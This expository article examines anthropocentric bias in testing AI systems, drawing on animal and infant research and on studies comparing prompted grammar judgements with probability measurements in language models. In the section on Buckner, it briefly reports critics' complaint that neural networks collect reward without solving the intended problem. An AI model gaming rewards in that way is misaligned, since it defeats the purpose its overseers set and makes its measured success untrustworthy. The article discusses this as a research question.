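# Anthropocentric bias in evaluating AI systems: how tests and prompts made for people distort measured abilities

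## What a test score can and cannot show about a machine

Anthropocentric bias is the habit of judging an AI system by human standards without good reason, and so missing or dismissing abilities it has. Its counterpart, anthropomorphic bias, is crediting a system with human qualities on too little evidence. Both are easy to fall into because most methods for measuring mental abilities were developed for people. Researchers have given AI systems IQ tests, the SAT (an American university admission test) and medical licensing exams. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a keynote lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, notes that such tests often rest on assumptions that do not hold for AI systems. An examiner can usually assume, without checking, that a human candidate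 understands what "tick one box" means, wants a good mark and has not memorised thousands of past papers.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the disputes concern large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the most common kind of model learns by trying to predict the next token in text. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

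The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A researcher can therefore find out how likely a model finds any given sentence without putting a question to it at all.

A prompt is the text that a user or researcher supplies for the model to continue. In a test, it contains the instructions, any worked examples and the question itself. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it may follow an exam question with more exam questions, as an exam paper would. A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further, on examples of instructions with suitable replies and on ratings of its answers, until it reliably responds to a question with an answer. When a base model does badly on a question-and-answer test, the format may therefore be part of the reason.

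### Performance, competence and construct validity

Researchers describe such cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, introduced in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate the verb. The same speaker easily follows "The dog who bit the cat barked" but may get lost if the sentence has another clause or two embedded in it, because working memory runs out even though the speaker knows the grammar. Firestone contrasts these failures of performance with a lack of competence, such as that of an English speaker who cannot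 follow a conversation in Mandarin because they have never learned the language.

The distinction between performance and competence might seem to treat a machine as a person, especially if competence is described as "knowledge". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this objection by redefining both terms. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour on a task matches some standard of success. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. "Ideal conditions" is the loosest part of the definition. If an evaluator counts conditions as ideal only once the system succeeds, no failure could ever count as evidence against its competence. Success is also weak evidence of competence if the prompt gives away half the solution. Much of the argument over particular models is about which kinds of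 help are fair.

Test-takers can perform well without being competent, or be competent and perform badly, a pattern that psychologists call a double dissociation. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but panics and fails. An examiner cannot identify either student from the mark alone. Language models can also fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a base model that cannot reply in the format of one psychological test but may show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative endings.

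A related notion is construct validity. By Mitchell's definition, a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability, or construct, it is meant to measure. A construct, such as reasoning by analogy, cannot be observed directly. A test that is valid for one population is not automatically valid for another. A licensing exam may be a decent guide to a human candidate's grasp of medicine, partly because a person who has learned enough to answer two hundred questions has usually learned a great deal else. A system that can retrieve near-copies of the questions from its training text can answer them without that wider knowledge. According to Mitchell, a machine can score well without the ability being tested through memorisation, retrieval of similar answers or exploitation of accidental cues. A badly fitting format can also give a low score to a machine that has the ability.

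### Animals and infants

Psychologists had to deal with both kinds of error long before computers could converse. The best-known false success is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in 1904 for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and recognising playing cards, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Observers first suspected that the trainer was signalling, but Hans performed just as well with the trainer away. An official study that year declared the abilities genuine, though it had ruled out only a dishonest trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied conditions that nobody had thought to vary, and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the questioner's face was out of sight. The horse had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop tapping, and, as Mitchell recounts, it could still read them when Pfungst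 tried to hold them back. Hans had a real and rather impressive competence, but it was not the one the questions were supposed to test.

With human infants, the worry is instead that behaviour may hide what they know. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that unsupported things fall, and they seem surprised when a face reappears in peek-a-boo, as if they did not know that hidden things still exist. But a baby might drop a toy because its grip is poor. Developmental psychologists therefore looked for measures that need no skilled movement. In a 1993 experiment, researchers showed infants of four and a half months puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or hung unsupported in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating object. Firestone takes this to show that they "knew about gravity all along", which is stronger than the measurement strictly supports.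 The longer looking shows that infants can tell the two scenes apart, but it takes further argument to conclude that they know about gravity.

An easier test can also mislead. In 2007 researchers showed infants a wooden circle with eyes trying to climb a hill. One shape helped it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers inferred that babies prefer those who behave well towards others. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes only. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the hinderer, and when the climber bounced in both, they chose the two shapes equally often. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured what the climber was trying to do. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found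 no significant preference for either character. Mitchell, who recounts these studies, regards this kind of back-and-forth as normal in developmental psychology and rare in AI evaluation.

Animals can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability it is meant to measure. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can see it only in a mirror, and counts touching the mark as a sign of self-recognition. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal might recognise itself but not care about the mark. Similarly, chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never speak English, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. In the 1970s, researchers removed that obstacle by raising a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and teaching him American Sign Language. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases, but he fell far behind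 human children with similar experience and never acquired the syntax. Firestone writes that after this accommodation "we might feel safer concluding" that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Accounting for performance limits can therefore strengthen the case that an ability is missing.

### Anthropofabulation and fair comparison

Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, have long used a rule called Morgan's Canon to avoid seeing too much in an animal's behaviour. The rule, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, forbids them to explain an action by a higher mental process where a lower one would do. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that the Canon does not prevent the opposite mistake of seeing too little, and distinguished three forms of it. Methodological anthropocentrism means choosing tasks at which humans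 excel without considering the animal's own skills or way of life. Evaluative anthropocentrism means treating animals as intelligent or interesting only insofar as they behave like us. Semantic anthropocentrism, Buckner's main concern, means defining a vague psychological term so strictly that only human-level ability satisfies it.

Buckner calls semantic anthropocentrism "anthropofabulation" when it is combined with an exaggerated picture of how people usually think. An example is the debate over whether chimpanzees have theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Both sides accept that chimpanzees respond to what a rival can see when they compete for something, and that they mostly fail in cooperative settings. Sceptics deny that this counts as theory of mind, because the real thing must work across very different situations. Yet Daniel Povinelli, a leading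 sceptic, concedes that even humans do not rely on such an ability in most everyday dealings with one another. That makes it a poor standard for distinguishing people from chimpanzees.

Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that where humans and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. In practice, this means treating both with equal scepticism and testing them under equal conditions. A review that Buckner cites found that nearly every experiment comparing theory of mind in humans and apes used unequal conditions. For example, captive apes were compared with free-ranging humans, children had a parent nearby while apes did not, and human subjects dealt with their own species while apes dealt with humans. Buckner acknowledges that someone could defend a typical human level as the right bar for terms that began in human psychology, and that a biased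 standard sometimes gives the correct verdict anyway. Buckner objects that the verdict then rests on a choice of definition that nobody has defended.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, extended the diagnosis of anthropocentric bias to neural networks, though the article deliberately leaves language aside. Critics had said that these systems need too much data, that tiny changes to an image fool them, that nobody can interpret them and that they find ways to collect reward without solving the problem. For example, AlphaGo had played over 100 million games against versions of itself before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, who could not have played more than 50,000 in his lifetime. Buckner replies that human learning draws on many more examples than common sense supposes, that human decisions are opaque too, and that people are notorious for gaming rewards. Buckner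 acknowledges that this doesn't prove that networks think as people do, but it does undercut any argument that treats these faults as peculiar to machines.

Firestone turned the same concern into practical rules for what comparative psychologists call species-fair comparison. The evidence comes from image-recognition systems of 2016 to 2020, which are now historical, but the reasoning does not depend on the technology. One rule is to give the machine human limits. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make a network label a cat a dog, which seemed to show that networks and people process images in profoundly different ways. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) placed a model of the human retina in front of the networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. The resulting pictures had visibly doglike features, and people who saw them briefly also answered "dog".

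Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give people the machine's constraints. Image-recognition networks had confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", answers that no person would volunteer. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they could not answer "stripes on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone (2019) restricted people to labels from that list, the participants agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. This modest result explains only part of why the networks' answers seem strange.

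A fair comparison sometimes requires giving people and machines different materials, just as a psychologist studying reward would offer a rat water and an adult money. Ullman and colleagues (2016) used human subjects to select cropped pictures, and found that human recognition collapses suddenly at a certain crop size, whereas a network's accuracy declines gradually. They inferred that people and the network use fundamentally different processes. But when Funke and colleagues (2020) selected the crops using the network, its accuracy fell as sharply as human recognition had.

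Firestone also describes a failure that these considerations do not explain. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was no better than guessing after a million examples. Human limitations could not explain the gap, since the humans did better. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks. Firestone accepts the result as a real deficit in those networks.

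### Millière and Rathkopf's taxonomy

The most direct application of these ideas to language models began as a short workshop paper, Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), which called two neglected biases Type-I and Type-II. The final article, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, calls them auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism.

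Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that when a model fails a test of some ability, the failure always shows that the ability is missing. It ignores auxiliary factors, meaning anything outside the tested ability that can make a capable system fail. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds in language models:

- Task demands are built into the test, such as having to pass explicit judgement on a sentence when the researcher only wants to know whether the model is sensitive to its grammar.
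- Computational bottlenecks limit how much processing the model may do before it answers. The human parallel is a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but succeeds at once with pen and paper.
- Interfering mechanisms are other processes inside the network that disrupt the one that would have given the right answer, rather as a bilingual child may stumble over a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way.

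A task demand excuses a low score only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand and seeing whether the score rises. The second depends on how they define the ability, and researchers who agree on all the results may still define it differently. Human experience is not much help in spotting demands, because a step that people find too trivial to mention can be a serious obstacle for a language model.

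Mechanistic chauvinism is the tendency to conclude, whenever a model reaches the right answers by a different process from the human one, that its solution lacks generality and its competence is not genuine. Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A model that had only stored a giant table of sums would not be competent, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table, but one that had learned a general procedure would be, even if no person adds that way. On their view, competence depends on how widely the method works. They distinguish this bias from the similar one of anthropofabulation by its target. The critics Buckner describes inflate the definition or the human score, while the chauvinist objects to the process.

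Millière and Rathkopf say that research has to begin with human abilities, but as a guide to what to look for rather than a list of conditions that any mind must meet. They accept part of the argument that humans are the only available standard, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. They add that if the definition of an ability includes the biological machinery that carries it out in people, a computer fails by definition, and no experiment could bear on the question.

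Millière and Rathkopf's most contentious claim is that researchers apply the performance/competence distinction "almost exclusively" to language models' successes, whereas psychologists who study humans apply it to both successes and failures. When a model scores well, researchers ask whether it cheated, but they tend not to question a bad score in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the motive is a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism. They offer no count of papers to support the claim, though Mitchell's lecture fits it, since it lists problems with AI benchmarks as reasons why scores may overestimate what a model can do. However, *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, a set of recommendations for such tests, cites several researchers besides Firestone who have looked for abilities that a test may conceal.

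Checking successes more carefully than failures may also be justified. Mitchell reports that benchmark questions turn up in training data rather often, and where such contamination is common, a high score deserves more suspicion than it would in a human exam. But this is no reason to leave failures unchecked, and only experiments on particular tests can establish how often a failure hides an ability.

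## Grammar: asking for a judgement or reading the model's probabilities

Linguists learn much of what they know about grammar by asking speakers whether a sentence sounds right. Researchers can ask a language model the same question, or they can calculate the probability the model assigns to the sentence. The two methods often disagree, especially for small models, and several conclusions about whether models have learned grammar depended on which method the researchers used.

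### One pair of sentences, two tests

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" form a minimal pair: they differ in one targeted feature, the agreement between subject and verb, and only one of them is acceptable. To use direct probability measurement, a researcher runs each sentence through the model, adds up the logarithms of the word probabilities and checks whether

log P(Every child has studied) > log P(Every child have studied)

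If so, the model passes. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum without changing which sentence scores higher. Both sentences begin with "Every child", so those words contribute equally and cancel. The result therefore depends mainly on the probability of "has" compared with "have" after "Every child", plus any difference in how probable "studied" is after each. The sentences have the same length and almost the same vocabulary, so neither factor can decide the result.

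The alternative is a metalinguistic prompt, which asks the model to judge a piece of language. The researcher numbers the two sentences, asks "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and tells the model to reply with 1 or 2. The model passes if it gives the right digit a higher probability than the wrong one. The researcher then swaps the sentences and asks again, in case the model favours one of the digits.

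To pass this version, the model needs the same sensitivity to agreement as before. It must also connect "better English sentence" with grammar, keep track of which number belongs to which sentence, and give its choice as a digit. A model might fail at any of these steps, so Millière and Rathkopf classify the question as a task demand.

### How far the two methods agree

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured the effect of asking a model a question instead of reading its probabilities. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned subject-verb agreement should assign "are" a higher probability than "is". Suppose a researcher quotes those words in a prompt and asks which word is most likely to come next. The question is about probabilities the model already computes, so a model that handled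 it perfectly would assign the same ones as before, and any difference is an effect of the question.

They ran four experiments, which move step by step away from plain word prediction.

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Materials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word prediction | The last word of a sentence | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items |
| Word comparison | The likelier of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow/interview" | 395 pairs |
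| Sentence judgement | Whether a single sentence is good English | 735 minimal pairs |
| Sentence comparison | Which of two sentences is better | The same 735 pairs |

The news items dated from March 2023, after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised them. Hu and Levy tested six models, now historical: three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation. Each task had three kinds of prompt: a short question placed right before the sentence, an instruction that opened by calling the model a helpful writing assistant, and a more elaborate question that put more text between the sentence and the answer.

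Direct measurement gave the best score in nearly every comparison. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words best when it received the instruction. Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed on individual items by correlating how strongly a model favoured the right answer under each method. The correlation generally weakened as the prompt became less direct and as the task moved away from predicting the next word. Prompts that showed both sentences together did better than those that asked about one at a time, at least for models that scored above chance.

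Hu and Levy conclude only that a bad score on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model has failed to learn a rule. They used no worked examples in their prompts and tested no chat models, so their results do not show how large the effect is elsewhere. Direct measurement also did not always produce the higher score. In a small trial in Mandarin Chinese with one OpenAI model, it scored 0.6 on sentence comparison, while the prompts scored 0.8. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may process a Chinese sentence poorly without context, and that a prompt in Chinese supplies some.

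The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that models' errors cannot be excused in this way. A person who stumbles over a long sentence can recover with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, so Katzir holds that its errors show what it lacks. Hu and Levy reply that the relevant comparison is between different texts, because a model may assign the right probabilities to sentences on their own and still fail to use that information when the sentences appear inside a question. They add that models often correct such errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them reason in writing.

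### Eighty sentences, ten times each

The best-known negative result came from asking models directly whether sentences were grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, collected 80 sentences, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each of eight phenomena. These phenomena included adjective order and centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. One ungrammatical example begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and lacks the verb that would say what the athlete did with the trophy. The researchers put the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" before each sentence.

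They tested each of three OpenAI models ten times on every sentence between November 2022 and February 2023, collecting 2,400 answers. Accuracy was 59.0% for text-davinci-002, 55.6% for text-davinci-003 and 57.0% for ChatGPT, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall, 74.7% of the answers were yes, as were 89.1% of those from text-davinci-003. That model was almost always right about grammatical sentences, but its estimated accuracy on ungrammatical ones was between 8% and 19%. None of the three models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences.

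The models' answers also varied between repetitions. On average, a model gave its less frequent answer 1.84 times out of ten, where the maximum possible is five. Dentella and colleagues checked whether this inconsistency explained the low accuracy by counting only the answer each model gave more often. The pattern stayed much the same, though scores were somewhat higher on grammatical sentences and even lower on ungrammatical ones.

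Dentella and colleagues argue that anyone who has learned a rule can both apply it and recognise violations of it. English speakers accept "I ate an apple" and reject "I eated an apple", however often they hear them. People waver a little when they are tired or distracted, but a model does not get tired or distracted, so it ought to be at least as consistent. Judging sentences also does not depend on schooling, since linguists obtain reliable judgements even from speakers of dying language varieties who may have had no formal education. The point about schooling is probably Dentella and colleagues' best answer to the charge that the question imposes an artificial burden, because it suggests that the burden is very small, at least for people. They asked 80 native speakers of English the same question about the same sentences.

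The result is weaker as evidence about what the models had learned. We would expect a model that has trouble with the question to show a strong tendency to say yes, and that tendency would hide any ability to tell the sentences apart. Part of the instability may also arise because such systems pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the probabilities stay the same.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the models on minimal pairs instead. They paired the original sentences with counterparts and added new material. According to Millière's summary, the models scored at or near the maximum on most of the phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, on which people are also close to chance. The difference in surprisal within a pair also strongly predicted human judgements. Surprisal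 is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a less probable sentence has a higher surprisal.

The original team, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), was not persuaded. In *Reply to Hu et al*, they point out that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the old one, so it was hardly a re-evaluation. They also object that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues compared probabilities from models with yes-or-no judgements from people, and had no human data from the new method. They cite Hu and Levy's own finding that the two kinds of measurement differ.

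Another complaint is about scoring in the part of the new study that did use prompts, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared to judge sentences better than people. The models were supposed to reply C for correct or N for incorrect, but one reply was "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the researchers scored it as a correct answer. This casts doubt on the claim that the models did better than people at explicit judgement, but does not affect the probability results.

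The objection that does affect them is that they rely on comparison, while people can say that a single sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a better version of it. Leivada and colleagues reason that if probability reflects grammar, some level of surprisal should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they found in the other team's data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. They note that this is almost identical to the accuracy in the original study. But accuracy in the original study was low because the models tended to answer yes, text-davinci-003 most of all, whereas in the reanalysis the probabilities of good and bad sentences overlapped.

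Unequal test conditions can also put the models at a disadvantage. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at verb agreement across nested clauses, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people were tested on.

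### Why no cut-off separates good sentences from bad

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept that probability gives no clean cut-off, and they argue that nobody should have expected one. The probability of a sentence depends on its grammar, but also on how likely anyone is to want to say such a thing. Their model of how sentences arise has a speaker who picks a message m and then expresses it, either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

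P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over every m and g

Suppose errors are rare and occur with a small probability ε. For a grammatical sentence s, one term then outweighs all the others:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

For its ungrammatical partner s′, which is one error away from expressing the same message, the result is

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here A is a roughly constant term that accounts for the number of possible errors and for other messages that a similar slip could have garbled. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m), leaving a difference that depends only on the error. This justifies using minimal pairs. Two unrelated sentences have different messages, so their log P(m) terms do not cancel, and the difference between those terms can easily outweigh the effect of grammar.

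GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for example, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom mention several moons. The two sentences differ by only one letter, but a fair pair must also share a message. A model that assigns a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" may likewise do so because the name is rare.

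Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using a small and a much larger model for each language. As they predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. The difference between those probabilities also correlated with the difference in human acceptability ratings. They expected this second correlation to be weaker for badly matched pairs, and it was in English but not clearly in Chinese.

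They then mixed all the English sentences together and measured how well probability separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical. Their measure gives the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. No version of the score exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. On standard minimal pairs, the same models chose correctly about 80% of the time. Both figures give the chance of ranking a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one, so matching the sentences helps by only about five points over the best corrected score.

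The account shows that overlapping probabilities do not imply missing grammar. It does not show that models can do what Leivada and colleagues asked about, which is to label a sentence on its own. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues think it unfair to demand this of raw probabilities, and compare it to testing a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model has learned about agreement or word order. It is less convincing as a defence of the claim that models have humanlike abilities, because people can label single sentences.

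### The demand gap

If the question is itself an obstacle, it should trouble weak models more than strong ones. Developmental psychologists see this pattern in children. Infants of six to nine months can look towards an object that someone names well before they can name it themselves. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models. They distinguish a test's demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because the child also has to read.

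They used 13 base models from five openly available families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral), with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they compared a metalinguistic prompt with direct measurement on 650 pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs, and on the pairs from the Dentella dispute. They made the same comparison for word prediction, using short passages whose last word depends on the whole text.

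For reasoning, Hu and Frank contrasted production, in which the model has to write the answer, with forced choice, in which the researcher compares the probabilities of answers from a fixed list. They used puzzles in which the model completes a grid of digits, and trick questions. In one such question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. Hu and Frank argue that production is more demanding even though a model doesn't have to make physical movements to write. A model may assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one but give both a low probability, in which case it will usually write something else.

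The demand gap is the difference in score between the low-demand and the high-demand test of the same ability. Where answers are right or wrong, Hu and Frank measure it in log odds. The odds of success are the accuracy p divided by the error rate, so a model that scores 80% has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one that scores 60% has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For a model that scored 80% on the easy format and 60% on the hard one, the gap would be

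ln 4 − ln 1.5 ≈ 1.39 − 0.41 ≈ 0.98

The gap between 96% and 90% is also 0.98, because the odds are 24 and 9, so the harder format again multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The scale can therefore be used to compare weak and strong models, whereas a difference in percentage points would be misleading near the top of the range. For word prediction, Hu and Frank subtract one log probability from the other.

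Low-demand tests generally produced higher scores, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This pattern was formally tested as an interaction, meaning that the effect of the test format depends on model size.

| Ability | High-demand test | Low-demand test | Interaction with size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit puzzles | Write the missing digits | Compare listed answers | z = 2.631, p = 0.009 |
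| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare correct and tempting answers | Not significant |
| Word prediction | Ask for the next word | Read its probability | t = 7.654, p = 0.005 |
| Grammar | Ask which sentence is better | Compare sentence probabilities | z = 1.995, p = 0.0461 |

The trick questions fit badly for another reason. Larger models did not do better on them, because they strongly preferred the tempting answer. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but were much more likely to write something else.

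The Pythia family was an exception on both reasoning tasks because its gap hardly changed with model size. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia had about a tenth as much training data as the other families. On grammar, the gap was flat for both Pythia and OLMo. Both families' prompted answers were not appreciably better than chance at any size tested, so the larger models showed no sign of overcoming the demand. Hu and Frank suggest that the gap might start to close in still larger versions.

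Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. On word prediction, the directly measured score rose quickly and then levelled off, while the prompted score climbed more steadily. On the digit puzzles, improvement appeared earlier with forced choice than with production. The interaction between test method and training time was significant for both tasks (t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 for word prediction; z = 2.639, p = 0.008 for the puzzles). The researchers left out the other two tasks because even the fully trained model did badly on the high-demand versions. The point in training at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on the test.

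The four tasks do not support this conclusion equally well. Guessing raises scores much more in forced choice than in free writing. On the trick questions, a model with no relevant ability could score 50% by choosing at random between two answers and perhaps 5% by writing, a gap of about 2.9. Some of the shrinkage on the reasoning tasks could therefore come from small models guessing, in which case it would not be evidence of hidden ability. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% under either method, but its interaction only just reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Word prediction gives the clearest result, but a demand gap is also least surprising there, since the direct test measures exactly what training optimised.

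### When asking works better

Hu and Frank's results suggest that prompts should catch up with probabilities as models improve, and in some newer models prompts now do better. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 chat-style models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. The tests were about focus, the way that stress on a word can change what a sentence means. If Mary gave her teacher one book and her friend another, and nothing else to anyone, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

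Pasternak wrote 282 minimal pairs of this kind, each with a context that only one of the sentences suited. One context is the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", and the natural reply is "Phil gave a book to the senator", with the stress on "senator". Written text has no audible stress, so Pasternak marked it in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, which gave 2,256 pairs. Pasternak tested each model by comparing probabilities directly, by making it choose between sentences A and B, and by asking it a yes-or-no question about each sentence separately.

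Direct measurement beat chance for all 17 models. It also beat the prompts in the smaller models, as earlier work would predict, but the forced-choice question did much better in the three largest Gemma 4 models. The best result was 95.3%, from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with one of two wordings of the forced-choice prompt; it scored 91.7% with the other. The yes-or-no question generally did worse than forced choice, especially in larger models. When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the sentences alone contained some clues to the answer, but far too few to explain the main results.

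Pasternak's explanation is that direct measurement has its own task demand. It measures how likely the model is to produce a sentence, and a chat model seldom puts a word in bold or capitals without a reason in the preceding text. This lowers the probability of both sentences and obscures the difference between them. In a forced choice, the odd formatting is already in the model's input, and the two sentences appear side by side, which makes it clearer what the question is about.

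Pasternak went on to test this explanation. If unusual formatting hurts direct measurement, stranger formatting should hurt it more. Pasternak replaced the bold and capitals with random strings of symbols, so that a stressed "swam" became "$:#swam#:$". Accuracy generally fell, but direct measurement lost more than forced choice did, even after a correction for its higher starting accuracy in many models. Forced choice significantly outperformed direct measurement in twelve cases, up from five. Direct measurement still beat chance in every model. The experiment covers only a small part of language, and Pasternak suggests looking for the same effect in dialects, false statements and grammatical nonsense.

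The result also matters because researchers often cannot choose their method. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for its chat models. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, the company also removed access to most of another model's probabilities. For such closed systems, asking for a judgement may be the only option. Pasternak's results with larger models suggest that it need not be a bad one if the question offers two sentences to compare.

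### Whether the two methods measure the same thing

A model that judges grammar well may not be reporting on the probabilities it uses to write. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested this in *Language models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language* (2025). Pasternak reports that judgements from sufficiently large models were slightly but significantly more accurate than probabilities. However, the researchers found no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities when making those judgements. Pasternak cautions that this conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect.

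Pasternak suggests that both methods measure something real. A language model has to interpret text as well as produce it, and it may draw on different information for each. Prompts would then be closer to a test of comprehension, and probabilities to a test of production. If so, neither score can simply correct the other, and a researcher has to decide which ability the claim is about. Another reading of the finding is that a model's answers about grammar are a kind of factual knowledge, like knowing a recipe, and that only the probabilities reveal its command of the language. Even a perfect score on the prompts would then be irrelevant to that command.

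Another method is to examine the network itself instead of its answers or sentence probabilities. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this with 25 models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Li and Kim recorded the last layer's list at the final punctuation mark. They averaged the lists for grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible lists. They classified a new sentence as grammatical if its list, measured from the overall average, pointed in that direction.

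They derived the direction from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then applied it to the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP. It clearly beat the same procedure with shuffled grammatical and ungrammatical labels on 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model and 94.0% in the best, Qwen3-14B.

Li and Kim also checked that the direction was not simply tracking probability. They derived it again from a sample in which the grammatical sentences were improbable and the ungrammatical ones probable. If the direction had been tracking probability, its accuracy on new sentences should have collapsed, but it fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. Removing the part of the signal that the direction shared with other properties, such as plausibility, also made little difference, except in some of the smaller models.

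This method comes closer to what Leivada and colleagues asked for, because it classifies one sentence at a time with a fixed cut-off, but it is not very accurate. In the five models with the strongest signal, successful tests in English averaged 66.6%, compared with the 58% to 60% that Leivada and colleagues obtained from surprisal on different sentences. Li and Kim deliberately chose a very simple method, and note that Wang and colleagues (2026) reached higher accuracy with a more flexible one. When used to compare the sentences within a pair, Li and Kim's method did up to 13.4 points worse than probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in larger ones.

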